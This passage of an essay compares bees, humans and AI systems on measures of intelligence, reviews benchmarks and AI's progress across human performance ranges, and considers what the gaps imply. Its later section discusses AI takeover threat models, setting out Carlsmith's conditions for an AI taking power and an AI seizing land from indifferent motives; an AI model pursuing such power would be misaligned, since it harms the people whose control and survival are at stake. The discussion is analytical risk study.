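Bees might still lose points in very simple environments. One of Legg and Hutter's examples rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. Bitterman's bees never improved at nearly the same problem, in which they had to leave the colour they had just fed on. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for one 16 times as large. The two-step box that no untrained bumblebee opened alone is similar, since the first step brings no reward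 by itself.

A person would probably solve both problems quickly. But Legg and Hutter don't know how well humans would do in more complex environments. They wonder whether we would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from our senses.

### Two scores from the same results

Suppose a bee, a human and a machine each face three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. The rewards in this table are invented.

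| Complexity | Weight | Bee | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 0.234 | 0.279 | 0.282 |
| **Hardest environment with a reward of at least 0.6** | | 2 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits |

Universal intelligence scores minds with a weighted sum, which makes the bee-human gap about 12 times the human-machine gap. If we instead compare the hardest environment each mind can handle, the human-machine gap is larger, at 5 bits versus 3 bits for the bee-human gap.

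The weighted sum gives almost no credit for success in hard environments. Suppose we add a 20-bit environment in which only the machine earns anything. The machine's weighted sum rises by about a millionth, but its lead over the human in the last row grows from 5 bits to 15. The last row's weakness is that someone has to choose the pass mark. Without the added environment, lowering the mark from 0.6 to 0.5 means the human also passes the 10-bit environment and ties with the machine.

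Differences in the weighted sum have a clear meaning because the sum is proportional to the average reward an agent would earn in environments picked at random, with simple ones more likely. Once the weights are chosen, the ratios between the gaps in agents' scores are fixed, whereas a ranking alone would leave them open.

The formula also limits how far anything could score above humans. If humans already earn most of the available reward in simple environments, a superintelligence can't score much higher, however well it does in complex ones. The gap between bees and humans would then be larger than the gap between humans and a superintelligence, unless bees also scored nearly as high as humans. Nobody has measured whether humans are that close to the maximum.

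### Problems with the weights

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in each one and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which they say is not straightforward to build.

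A bee could take a test of this type if experimenters used the arms of a maze for actions, colours for observations and sugar for rewards. But a summer forager has only a few weeks to take it, and nobody can erase her memory between environments. The experimenters could use a new bee each time, although the score would then describe the colony rather than an individual. The score would also depend on the choice of signals, because a bee might solve a problem with colours and fail the same problem, at the same complexity, with sounds.

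Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can change the scores completely. For example, we can choose a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the total weight to an environment where one first action brings full reward for ever and any other brings none. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that doesn't scores below 0.001.

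Leike and Hutter prove that for any behaviour a computer could produce, including doing nothing, some choice of reference machine makes that behaviour score as close to the maximum as we like. So if a computer could simulate a bee, then under some reference machine the bee would score almost as high as the most intelligent agent possible.

Leike and Hutter consider the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and Legg and Hutter found that natural choices had little effect on the order of simple agents. But the gaps between agents can change a lot even when their order doesn't. In the table, the human does at least as well as the bee in every environment, and the machine does at least as well as the human, so no weights could reverse the order. However, if another reference machine swapped the complexities of the first and last environments, the bee-human gap would be 1.1 times the human-machine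 gap instead of 12 times.

Others object to favouring simplicity at all. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious basis for thinking simpler environments are more likely to be real. A meadow with changing weather, flowers and predators would presumably need a very long description, so universal intelligence would give almost no weight to the environment that matters most to a bee.

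### The C-test and difficulty in bits

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) measures the difficulty of individual puzzles rather than trying to average over all possible environments. His test is a new version of the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. It asks for the next terms of a sequence, such as a list of Mediterranean countries that runs clockwise from Italy.

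The measure of difficulty comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-two logarithm of the number of steps the program takes to produce the answer, using the program with the smallest total. If that program is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 (2^10) steps, the difficulty is 30 bits. Levin devised a search that tries many programs and gives the shorter ones more time. It would find this answer within about 2^20 × 2^10 = 2^30 steps, and each extra bit of difficulty doubles that number.

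The original C-test used programs for a very simple computer. The new version uses a small language model as the computer and ordinary English as the programming language. A description of the pattern takes more bits if the model assigns its wording a lower probability, given the start of the sequence. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits. The number of steps is the number of tokens, or chunks of text, that the model processes.

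Each puzzle also needs one answer that is clearly best. The series *a, b, b, c, c* fails this requirement because the next letter is *c* if the rule is to write the *n*th letter *n* times, but *d* if the rule is to write *a* once and every later letter twice, and neither rule is much simpler. Of 151 candidate puzzles, 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B. That model had to continue each sequence correctly, but it could use a hint or even the full rule, so a weak model can certify puzzles that much stronger models fail without help.

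Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each sequence. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that harder puzzles always had lower success rates. With the two other reference models, it was −0.53 and −0.72. Just counting the characters in a description of the whole sequence gives −0.70, so the theory improves only modestly on a much cruder method.

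A model's ability is the difficulty at which it would solve half the puzzles. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, falls from two-thirds at 129 bits to one-third at 190 bits. For the small model OLMo-2-7B, the same drop happens between about 8 and 10 bits.

### Is the C-test a ratio scale?

Hernández-Orallo describes these abilities as lying on a ratio scale, which would mean that changing the reference model changes only the unit. The results roughly agree. Abilities measured with the weakest reference model were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and the straight lines relating the models' results passed close to zero. Hernández-Orallo calls this "just an empirical check".

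The check is useful but can't settle the spacing, because squaring the abilities can change which gap is larger without changing whether they pass. If one set of abilities is always 1.46 times another, its squares are always about 2.13 times the other's. Suppose three minds have abilities of 10, 60 and 100 bits. The lower gap is larger, at 50 bits against 40. Squaring the abilities gives 100, 3,600 and 10,000, which makes the upper gap larger, at 6,400 against 3,500.

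The best argument for using bits is that each one doubles the work of a search. But someone could still prefer to count search steps, which would make a 10-bit lead a factor of 1,024. The check gives some reason to use bits instead, because step counts would not be proportional from one reference model to another.

No humans or animals took the test, so neither has a place on its scale yet. A bee couldn't take it as it stands because the sequences are in English and rely on knowledge of subjects such as chess openings. We could replace the words with coloured discs and let the bee answer by flying to one of them. The bee would need many visits to learn a sequence, rather than seeing it once, so the experimenters would also have to decide how much practice to allow.

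Choosing the reference machine is harder. A language model can easily continue a list of months because it was trained on many calendars. A bee knows other things, such as how the sun moves across the sky. If we calculated difficulty from what each species already knows, the same puzzle would have a different number of bits for each, and there would be no common scale. A very simple computer, as in the original C-test, would avoid favouring either species. But we would still have to choose which simple computer to use, and the number of bits it gives might be a poor predictor of success for both.

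The new test also has no puzzles easy enough to separate weak minds. Its easiest ones need no hint, but they still have a difficulty of about 8 bits because the reference model has to process a few hundred tokens. If bees and fish both failed them, we couldn't tell which was closer to passing.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a task harder, such as its length. Level 0 means the task makes no demand of that type, and the top level is "5 or above".

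In a well-known test of understanding other minds, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

A language model applied these rules to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then estimated the abilities of 15 language models from how their success changed as the demands rose. Each model's resulting profile can help predict whether it will succeed at a new task. In a simplified example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For new types of task, these ratings gave better predictions than methods that worked directly from the text of the questions.

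The approach is useful for comparisons with bees because it rates tasks, not the minds that attempt them. Someone could rate experiments that bees have already done, such as matching one blue disc to another, without a bee having to read anything. But most would probably be at level 0 or 1 on every scale, which would hide the difference between an easy experiment and one that took researchers months to train bees for. The scales would need finer steps at the bottom and would also have to cover the senses and movement. Zhou and colleagues left out hearing, for example, because it doesn't apply to language models.

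Even then, we would have up to 18 gaps between a bee and a human instead of one. We would need weights to combine them, and a general factor from tests on humans or on bees couldn't supply weights for comparing the two.

### Calibrating the scales on humanity

The levels also need a unit, which Romero and colleagues take from their logarithmic scale. In the base-ten version, a task's level rises by one each time the share of the world's population that can do it falls by a factor of ten.

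Nobody has tested a representative sample of all humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from existing tests, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a question, the success rate of the people who answered it and a description of those people. The model then estimates the success rate for the whole world population, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language. When they used this method to predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, the best versions had low errors and mostly kept the questions in the same order of difficulty. After this calibration, current AI compared better with humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

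Romero and colleagues compare their approach to horsepower, a unit that James Watt introduced and that now applies to mills and light bulbs. Horsepower works for engines stronger than any horse because power is a physical quantity that we can measure without horses. Their scale uses the share of people who succeed at a task, so it can't extend beyond what people can do. With about eight billion people alive, a task that only one of them can do has a level of 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level at all, so the scale is of little use for measuring a superintelligence.

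A bee could in principle take some of the easier tasks if someone adapted them, but scoring it would require a scale that extends below 0, the level of a task that everyone can do. We might try to extend the scale by adding bees to the reference population. If there are 1,000 bees for each person, a task that every person and no bee can do has a level of 3. With a million bees for each person, the same task has a level of 6. Adding more bees would double the gap between bees and humans without any change in what either can do.

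### Tests that animals and machines have both taken

Human intelligence tests don't suit animals that can't read, and Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether they suit machines either. Language models, for example, often make mistakes when they add large numbers, but these may come partly from how the models process text rather than from weak arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues explain that the models process text in tokens, so a common number such as 100 may be one token while a longer number is split in odd places. The models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

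Some researchers adapt animal tests for machines. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) puts computer agents in a simulated world with versions of classic experiments. In one, an agent has to press a button for a reward, as a rat presses a lever. In another, it has to use a U-shaped block to pull food out of a danger zone, a task that resembles the string-pulling tests for bumblebees.

*CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on grid versions of rodent experiments. In the water maze, a mouse swims until it finds a hidden platform, and with practice it learns to use landmarks around the pool. The grid version keeps the hidden goal and the landmarks but leaves out the swimming. No rodent took the grid version. *CheeseBench* instead compares the models with success rates of 85 per cent for mice in the water maze and 90 per cent for mice pressing a lever, which the researchers estimated from published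 learning curves and treat only as rough reference points.

Other studies have tested real animals alongside AI. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), mice and computer agents had to cross an arena while avoiding a predator that punished them with blasts of air. The mice began avoiding the predator after one blast, while the agents typically needed several. About 70 per cent of the mice's paths followed walls, and the mice often stopped to watch, whereas the agents headed straight for the goal.

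*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) timed how long mice took to touch a small pink ball. For some mice, the ball was in the box when they arrived, and for others, researchers added it after ten minutes. The mice approached the ball sooner when it was added later. A standard AI agent in a similar simulation did the opposite, but changing how it learned from past experience removed most of the difference.

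Animals and AI have taken some of the same tests, in a loose sense. But these experiments mainly compare caution and curiosity, and it isn't clear that a mouse that hugs the wall is more or less intelligent than an agent that doesn't. The number of air blasts is closer to a measure of learning, but a mouse is born wary of open spaces and sudden danger, while the agent had to learn everything from its training. Chollet would want to allow for that difference before comparing them.

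Bees could take a test of this type, as could mice, people and learning programs. Experimenters would switch which of two colours comes with sugar and count each learner's mistakes after the switch. This count has a true zero and doesn't depend on language. We could use it to measure how far bees are behind humans at this one task, but we would learn almost nothing about superintelligence. If nothing signals the first switch, even a perfect learner has to make one mistake to discover it, and an attentive person may also need only one.

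## What AI's progress past human performance shows about the scale

At a number of tasks, AI systems have gone from worse than almost any human to better than all of them. If they improved at a steady rate, we could use the time they took to measure distances on the scale. Suppose a program needs 20 years to get from a bee's level to a weak human's, and one more year to pass the best human. The range of human ability would then be a twentieth as wide as the gap between the bee and the weak human. If the last step took another 20 years, the range and the gap would be equally wide, which would give some support to the claim that the bee-human gap is small compared with the differences among humans.

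### How much people differ

The research group AI Impacts argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the range among people is large compared with the range below them. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these researchers and students were probably already above average.

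Differences in output can exaggerate differences in ability, though. If a researcher's output is the product of four qualities, one who is three times as good as another on each will produce 81 times as much. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities that have natural units, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good.

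An experiment from the 1960s allows a more direct comparison with animals. It measured how many trials subjects needed to learn to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760 and the best humans 138. The children were slightly closer to the best humans than to the monkeys if we subtract the numbers of trials, but much closer to the monkeys if we divide them. They learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children. However, young children do not represent the bottom of the adult range, and the experiment tested only one task.

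### Decades in board games

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared in 1957 and probably played like a human beginner, with an Elo rating of about 800. No program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the crossing in checkers from about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could not date the start as precisely, but found that Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and passed the best player in 2017.

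AI Impacts (2020) also covers the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test of sorting photographs into categories.

| Task | Years to reach the bottom of the range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 |
| Checkers | About 4, at most 10 | About 38 |
| Go | Up to 19 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, to high professional level | – | About 20 |
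| Sorting photographs, from an untrained to a trained person | Over 14 | 3 |

The board games suggest a wide human range with little below it, while the photographs suggest a narrow range with a lot below it. But the photograph comparison, from an untrained to a trained person, may cover less of the human range than the board game comparison, from a beginner to a world champion.

A program that doesn't know the rules of chess can't play at all, so a complete chess program starts near the human range. This is why chess programs spent only a short time below beginner level. Bees, mice and stones can't play either, and they would all rank equally last. The short time below beginner level therefore doesn't show that bees are close to human beginners.

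Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human players. They gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The rating for 1957 is uncertain, but nothing in these figures suggests that the best human play was near a natural limit.

### Why the human range might be wide

The blogger Scott Alexander considers several explanations in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. The first, from AI Impacts, is that every generation adds harmful mutations, so people with the same basic brain design carry different numbers of faults. This could explain why similar brains perform so differently, since breaking a random part can make a machine much worse even if the machine was hard to design and would be hard to improve. Alexander thinks this still leaves a puzzle, because we would expect the average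 person to be much closer to Einstein than to a mouse.

Another possibility is that the human brain is very powerful but badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow no matter how fast the computer is. If weak players use their brains in this roundabout way, their chess could be almost as bad as chess can be, even though their brains are far more capable than a mouse's.

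On this theory, AI should take a long time to reach us at tasks our brains evolved for and then pass us quickly. The photographs fit this well. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving among them. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

The cars' overall performance may have been an average of very different abilities, with faster reflexes than any human but poor judgment on icy roads. Alexander found it surprising that such averages so often fell within the human range. One of his readers had a good explanation: people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like arithmetic.

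Alexander's last suggestion is that humans are so far beyond other animals that there is room for enormous differences among us. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Starting from zero, a program that gained four points a year would reach the chimp in five years, then take almost 38 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. A bee would presumably score below 10, so the average person would be about as far from Einstein as from a bee. Alexander invented these numbers to show that the idea is consistent. They fit the results from board games, but they don't account for why sorting photographs went so differently.

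### Faster progress in 2025 and 2026

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Professional forecasters' lead over the best bots | 20.03 points (second quarter of 2025) | 0.26 points (summer 2026) |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, can take specialists days. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models scored zero on this tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a record of 13 per cent, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38 per cent. OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score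 as 98 per cent, rounded up.

Some of the rise came from changes to the test. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed another seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a model would have lost the point on all 19 faulty problems, even a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62 per cent on the old version.

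Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so a model with 6 per cent was already ahead of nearly everyone. These 14 months therefore do not show AI crossing the human range. A full score is not the top of the scale either, because some problems are beyond what any human has managed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 problems that no human had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them and the others solved none.

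Forecasting comes closer to a real example of AI crossing the human range. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models predicted events better than the median member of the public but not as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably caught up. If they had only recently passed the public, they went from the public's level to the superforecasters' in not much more than a year.

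The figures in the table come from a separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead as 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, so the lead grew before it shrank. Part of that growth may have been chance, since each contest used only about a hundred questions. In Metaculus's analysis of spring 2026, the team of bots was 1.25 points behind, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, a number that fell to four by the summer.

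The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best score had reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it launched the model in November.

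This score is the share of projects a model can do, not its rank among humans. One person would probably fail most of the 240 projects too, because they require skills from different professions, such as animation and architecture, and few people have both.

### Does this refute Yudkowsky's drawing?

In 2025, before most of these results, a critic wrote that the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein in Yudkowsky's drawing had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He added that AI had crossed it in about five years, less than 7 per cent of the field's 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's models 4o and o1.

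The exchange confused several people on an AI forum. They thought the drawing was about how much intelligence is possible above Einstein, which the speed of AI progress doesn't settle. The person who raised the subject admitted he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then said there was nothing to take back, because he had been wrong about the time and hadn't thought they were discussing the space above Einstein.

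So the evidence counts against an expectation about speed that many people connected with the drawing, but not against the claim that the bee-human gap is small compared with the human-superintelligence gap. Even that expectation is hard to judge. A former colleague of Yudkowsky's remembered him predicting that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Another participant thought that even ten more years between the village idiot and Einstein would look close to a vertical line.

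Some defended the original picture by attributing the slow part of AI's progress to how language models are trained. These models learn from human writing, which takes them quickly to roughly human level, but there is much less writing by brilliant people to take them further. On this view, a different type of AI might still cross the human range quickly. A critic replied that measured progress hadn't slowed down as this theory implies.

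Others thought the models made up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. But few researchers have tried to make programs learn from fewer games, because programs can so easily play more against themselves. We therefore don't know how small this difference could be.

### Why time is a poor measure of distance

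We can infer distance on the scale from the time AI takes to cross it only if AI improves at a steady rate, and it doesn't. Computers became exponentially faster during the decades when chess programs crossed the range of human skill. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, we could measure distance in doublings of compute instead of years. That would correct for faster hardware but not for better algorithms.

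Spending more to run a model can also produce part of the gain immediately. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, while a system that made heavier use of the same model solved nine for $1,888. The July record on the Remote Labor Index also depended on extra resources. The model had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times what the others got, and a second AI agent inspected its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

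How researchers connect a model to a test can matter even more. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports the model's score with the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI must work out unfamiliar interactive tasks. OpenAI reports 99.9 per cent for the same model with a different set-up. If we measured distance by time, this gap of 37 points would count as zero, because both scores belong to the same model.

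The date when AI entered the human range in a field is also often hard to establish. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to time crossings of that range in several fields, but the project changed direction, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. AI took 49 years to cross the range in chess and three years in sorting photographs, so the range has no obvious width for intelligence as a whole.

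### One system in several places

By about 2015, image classifiers could sort photographs better than trained humans. But in guicost's comparison, a 2019 model that learned categories from a single example did only about as well as bees. Where such systems rank against humans and bees therefore depends on which visual task is used to judge them.

Language models have been uneven in stranger ways. According to *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, they could write letters in German and Japanese but muddled the characters' names after ten pages of a story, a combination unimaginable in a person. One reply defended their trouble with counting words by pointing out that they process text in tokens, so the task may be like asking a person to talk until they have said exactly 269 words that begin with T.

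Many of the simplest failures have since disappeared. In August 2026, the forecaster de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that models now know that probabilities add up to 100 per cent and can count the *r*s in "strawberry". A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The leading models also have fairly similar scores across technical fields. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

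The gap between models' performance on tests and on ordinary work has been slower to close. GPT-6 Astra, which had almost finished Tier 4, scored only about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's comparison. In the First Proof test, seven of its ten solutions were correct, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and research planning. The best two models averaged 65 per cent. They suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

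Newer models still show this difference. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models seem to have become more even at simple tasks and in technical fields, but they are still much better at problems with a checkable answer than at open-ended work. We could place GPT-6 Astra above almost every mathematician or below a competent office worker, depending on which kind of work we tested.

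## What would follow from a small gap or a large one

People who compare minds often want to show that a superintelligence could overpower us, that we couldn't understand it, that it would have no use for us, or that it would matter more than we do. Each conclusion depends on a particular difference between minds, and two minds far apart in one way may be close in another.

### Could a superintelligence overpower us as we overpower insects?

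A large lead in intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, though a person can easily destroy an ants' nest and it is natural to fear that a much more intelligent machine could do the same to a city. *Mosquitopia*, a book about whether people can live alongside mosquitoes, reports that mosquitoes still kill over a million people a year by spreading malaria and other diseases. They do this without any plan, because they are numerous and carry parasites and viruses that harm us. Only a few dozen of the 3,500 species are really dangerous, and humans may yet find a way to wipe those out, but so far our lead in intelligence has not been enough to do it.

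To assess whether AI could take power from humans, Carlsmith asks whether a system has three properties, rather than how intelligent it is overall. It must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Its picture of the world must also be accurate enough for it to predict what it would gain from power over people.

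A system could have all three properties and still be worse than most people at cooking or writing poetry. Another system could surpass every mathematician but make no plans of its own, in which case the main danger would come from people misusing it. Bees can sting a beekeeper, but as far as anyone knows they can't plan to end beekeeping, and that inability explains more about their powerlessness than any overall score would.

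An AI may not need a large lead in intelligence to defeat people, since a strong human chess player can beat a weaker one almost every time. Speed and numbers would also matter in a conflict, so a million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good general might be very hard to beat.

People also harm insects without fighting them, as when a builder covers a meadow with houses. An AI could harm us the same way if it controlled enough land and energy and didn't care what happened to us. We can't infer from the size of the gap between bees and humans whether an AI would do this.

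Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. He doesn't find this very reassuring. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### Could we follow its thoughts?

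A beginner can't reliably predict a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could do that would play as well as the grandmaster. So a fairly small gap is enough to stop us from predicting what a superintelligence would do next. But a beginner can often understand a move once someone explains it, which a bee can't do.

We would be in the bee's position only if we could not understand a superintelligence however well it explained itself. This could happen if it had a type of thought that humans lack, which Deutsch considers impossible, or if the difference in degree were extreme. Suppose an argument has ten billion steps and no shorter version. A person reading one step a second without stopping would need about 317 years to finish it. A computer could check the steps for us, but we would then know that the argument was correct without really understanding it.

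We may not need to follow all of a superintelligence's thoughts, though. Most people can use a weather forecast, but few could work through the calculations behind it. If a superintelligence told us honestly what it was going to do and how that would affect us, we could make plans and agreements without understanding most of its reasoning.

### Why we don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, broadly rejects a common reply to people who hope that a superintelligence would trade with us. The reply is that we don't trade with ants, because they have nothing we want and we could just take it if they did. But ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, find leaks inside walls or leave our kitchens, and we can't get most of these services by force.

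Grace also estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could clean it for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. She leaves out the cost of supervising the ants, and customers might not like them, but she makes a fair case that ants could be worth hiring for some jobs.

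According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or offer to pay for it. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and stable identity they would need to keep a promise. Even a simple agreement would help both sides. If we could offer the ants in a house a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving, they would get a meal and we wouldn't need poison.

An AI can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Grace accepts that we may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things we can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything we can. But she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and we might stay useful for some niche tasks for a while.

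### Would it be worth trading with us?

In online discussions of Grace's essay, some readers thought it made too much of communication. They argued that a common language wouldn't be much use because ants can't adapt their behaviour to an unfamiliar job. Others replied that many of the jobs would take only about as much understanding as a dog has. People have far more than that, so the comparison with ants seems to support Grace on this point.

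Dogs and horses raise a harder problem for her. We can communicate with them to some extent, but we mostly own and breed them instead of bargaining with them. When cars and tractors could do the work of horses more cheaply, people kept far fewer horses. One commenter listed four conditions for trade with ants: easy communication, ants that keep their bargains, tasks they can do reliably, and no technology that does the same tasks with fewer resources. The commenter expected the last condition to fail for humans and superintelligences, because a machine could do anything a human does with fewer resources.

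Economists answer part of this worry with the idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or build 20 fences, while a person can write one report or build two fences. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for every fence it builds, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person sells fences to the machine's owner for one report each, both sides gain.

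But this only shows that trade is better than leaving each other alone. If the land that feeds the person could instead power a second machine, which could build 20 fences in the hour, ten times as many as the person, an AI that wanted fences and didn't care about people would do better to take the land. Something similar happens in nature. Organisms exchange services and resources much as merchants do, but may reject a beneficial exchange if another partner offers a better one (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016, *Biological trade and markets*).

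Grace seems right that we don't trade with ants largely because we can't make agreements with them, and that people who compare us to ants tend to imagine the comparison wrongly. But being able to make agreements wouldn't protect us for long if machines could do everything more cheaply than we can and could take what we need to live. Whether they would have a use for us depends on what we cost compared with the alternatives for each task, which a general measure of intelligence doesn't include. How they treat us may not depend only on our usefulness, since many people keep cats that have never caught a mouse.

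### Do people think more intelligent minds matter more?

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report on how many AI systems might come to look like candidates for moral concern, Shiller (2026) writes that how much moral status people see in an animal correlates strongly with its general intelligence. He offers no data for this, but it fits the way many people rank chimpanzees above dogs and dogs above goldfish. He expects a similar trend for AI.

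Surveys suggest that people don't yet treat AI this way. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 things, from a rock to an adult human. The participants thought Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was about as good at planning and self-control as a chicken. But they thought ChatGPT could feel no more pleasure or pain than a rock, and they considered it less wrong to mistreat any of the 14 AI systems than to mistreat an ant.

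For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as sentient (able to feel), autonomous, both or neither. Calling it sentient increased moral concern for AI more than calling it autonomous did, but calling it autonomous increased perceived threat more. Autonomy is not the same as intelligence, but the result suggests that people at least partly separate what a mind can do from what it can feel.

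### Neuron counts as a measure of moral weight

These surveys measure what people believe, and people could be wrong about which minds matter. Some writers have proposed weighting each animal's welfare by its number of neurons. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken and about 86,000 times as many as a bee, so the same amount of welfare would count that many times as much in a human.

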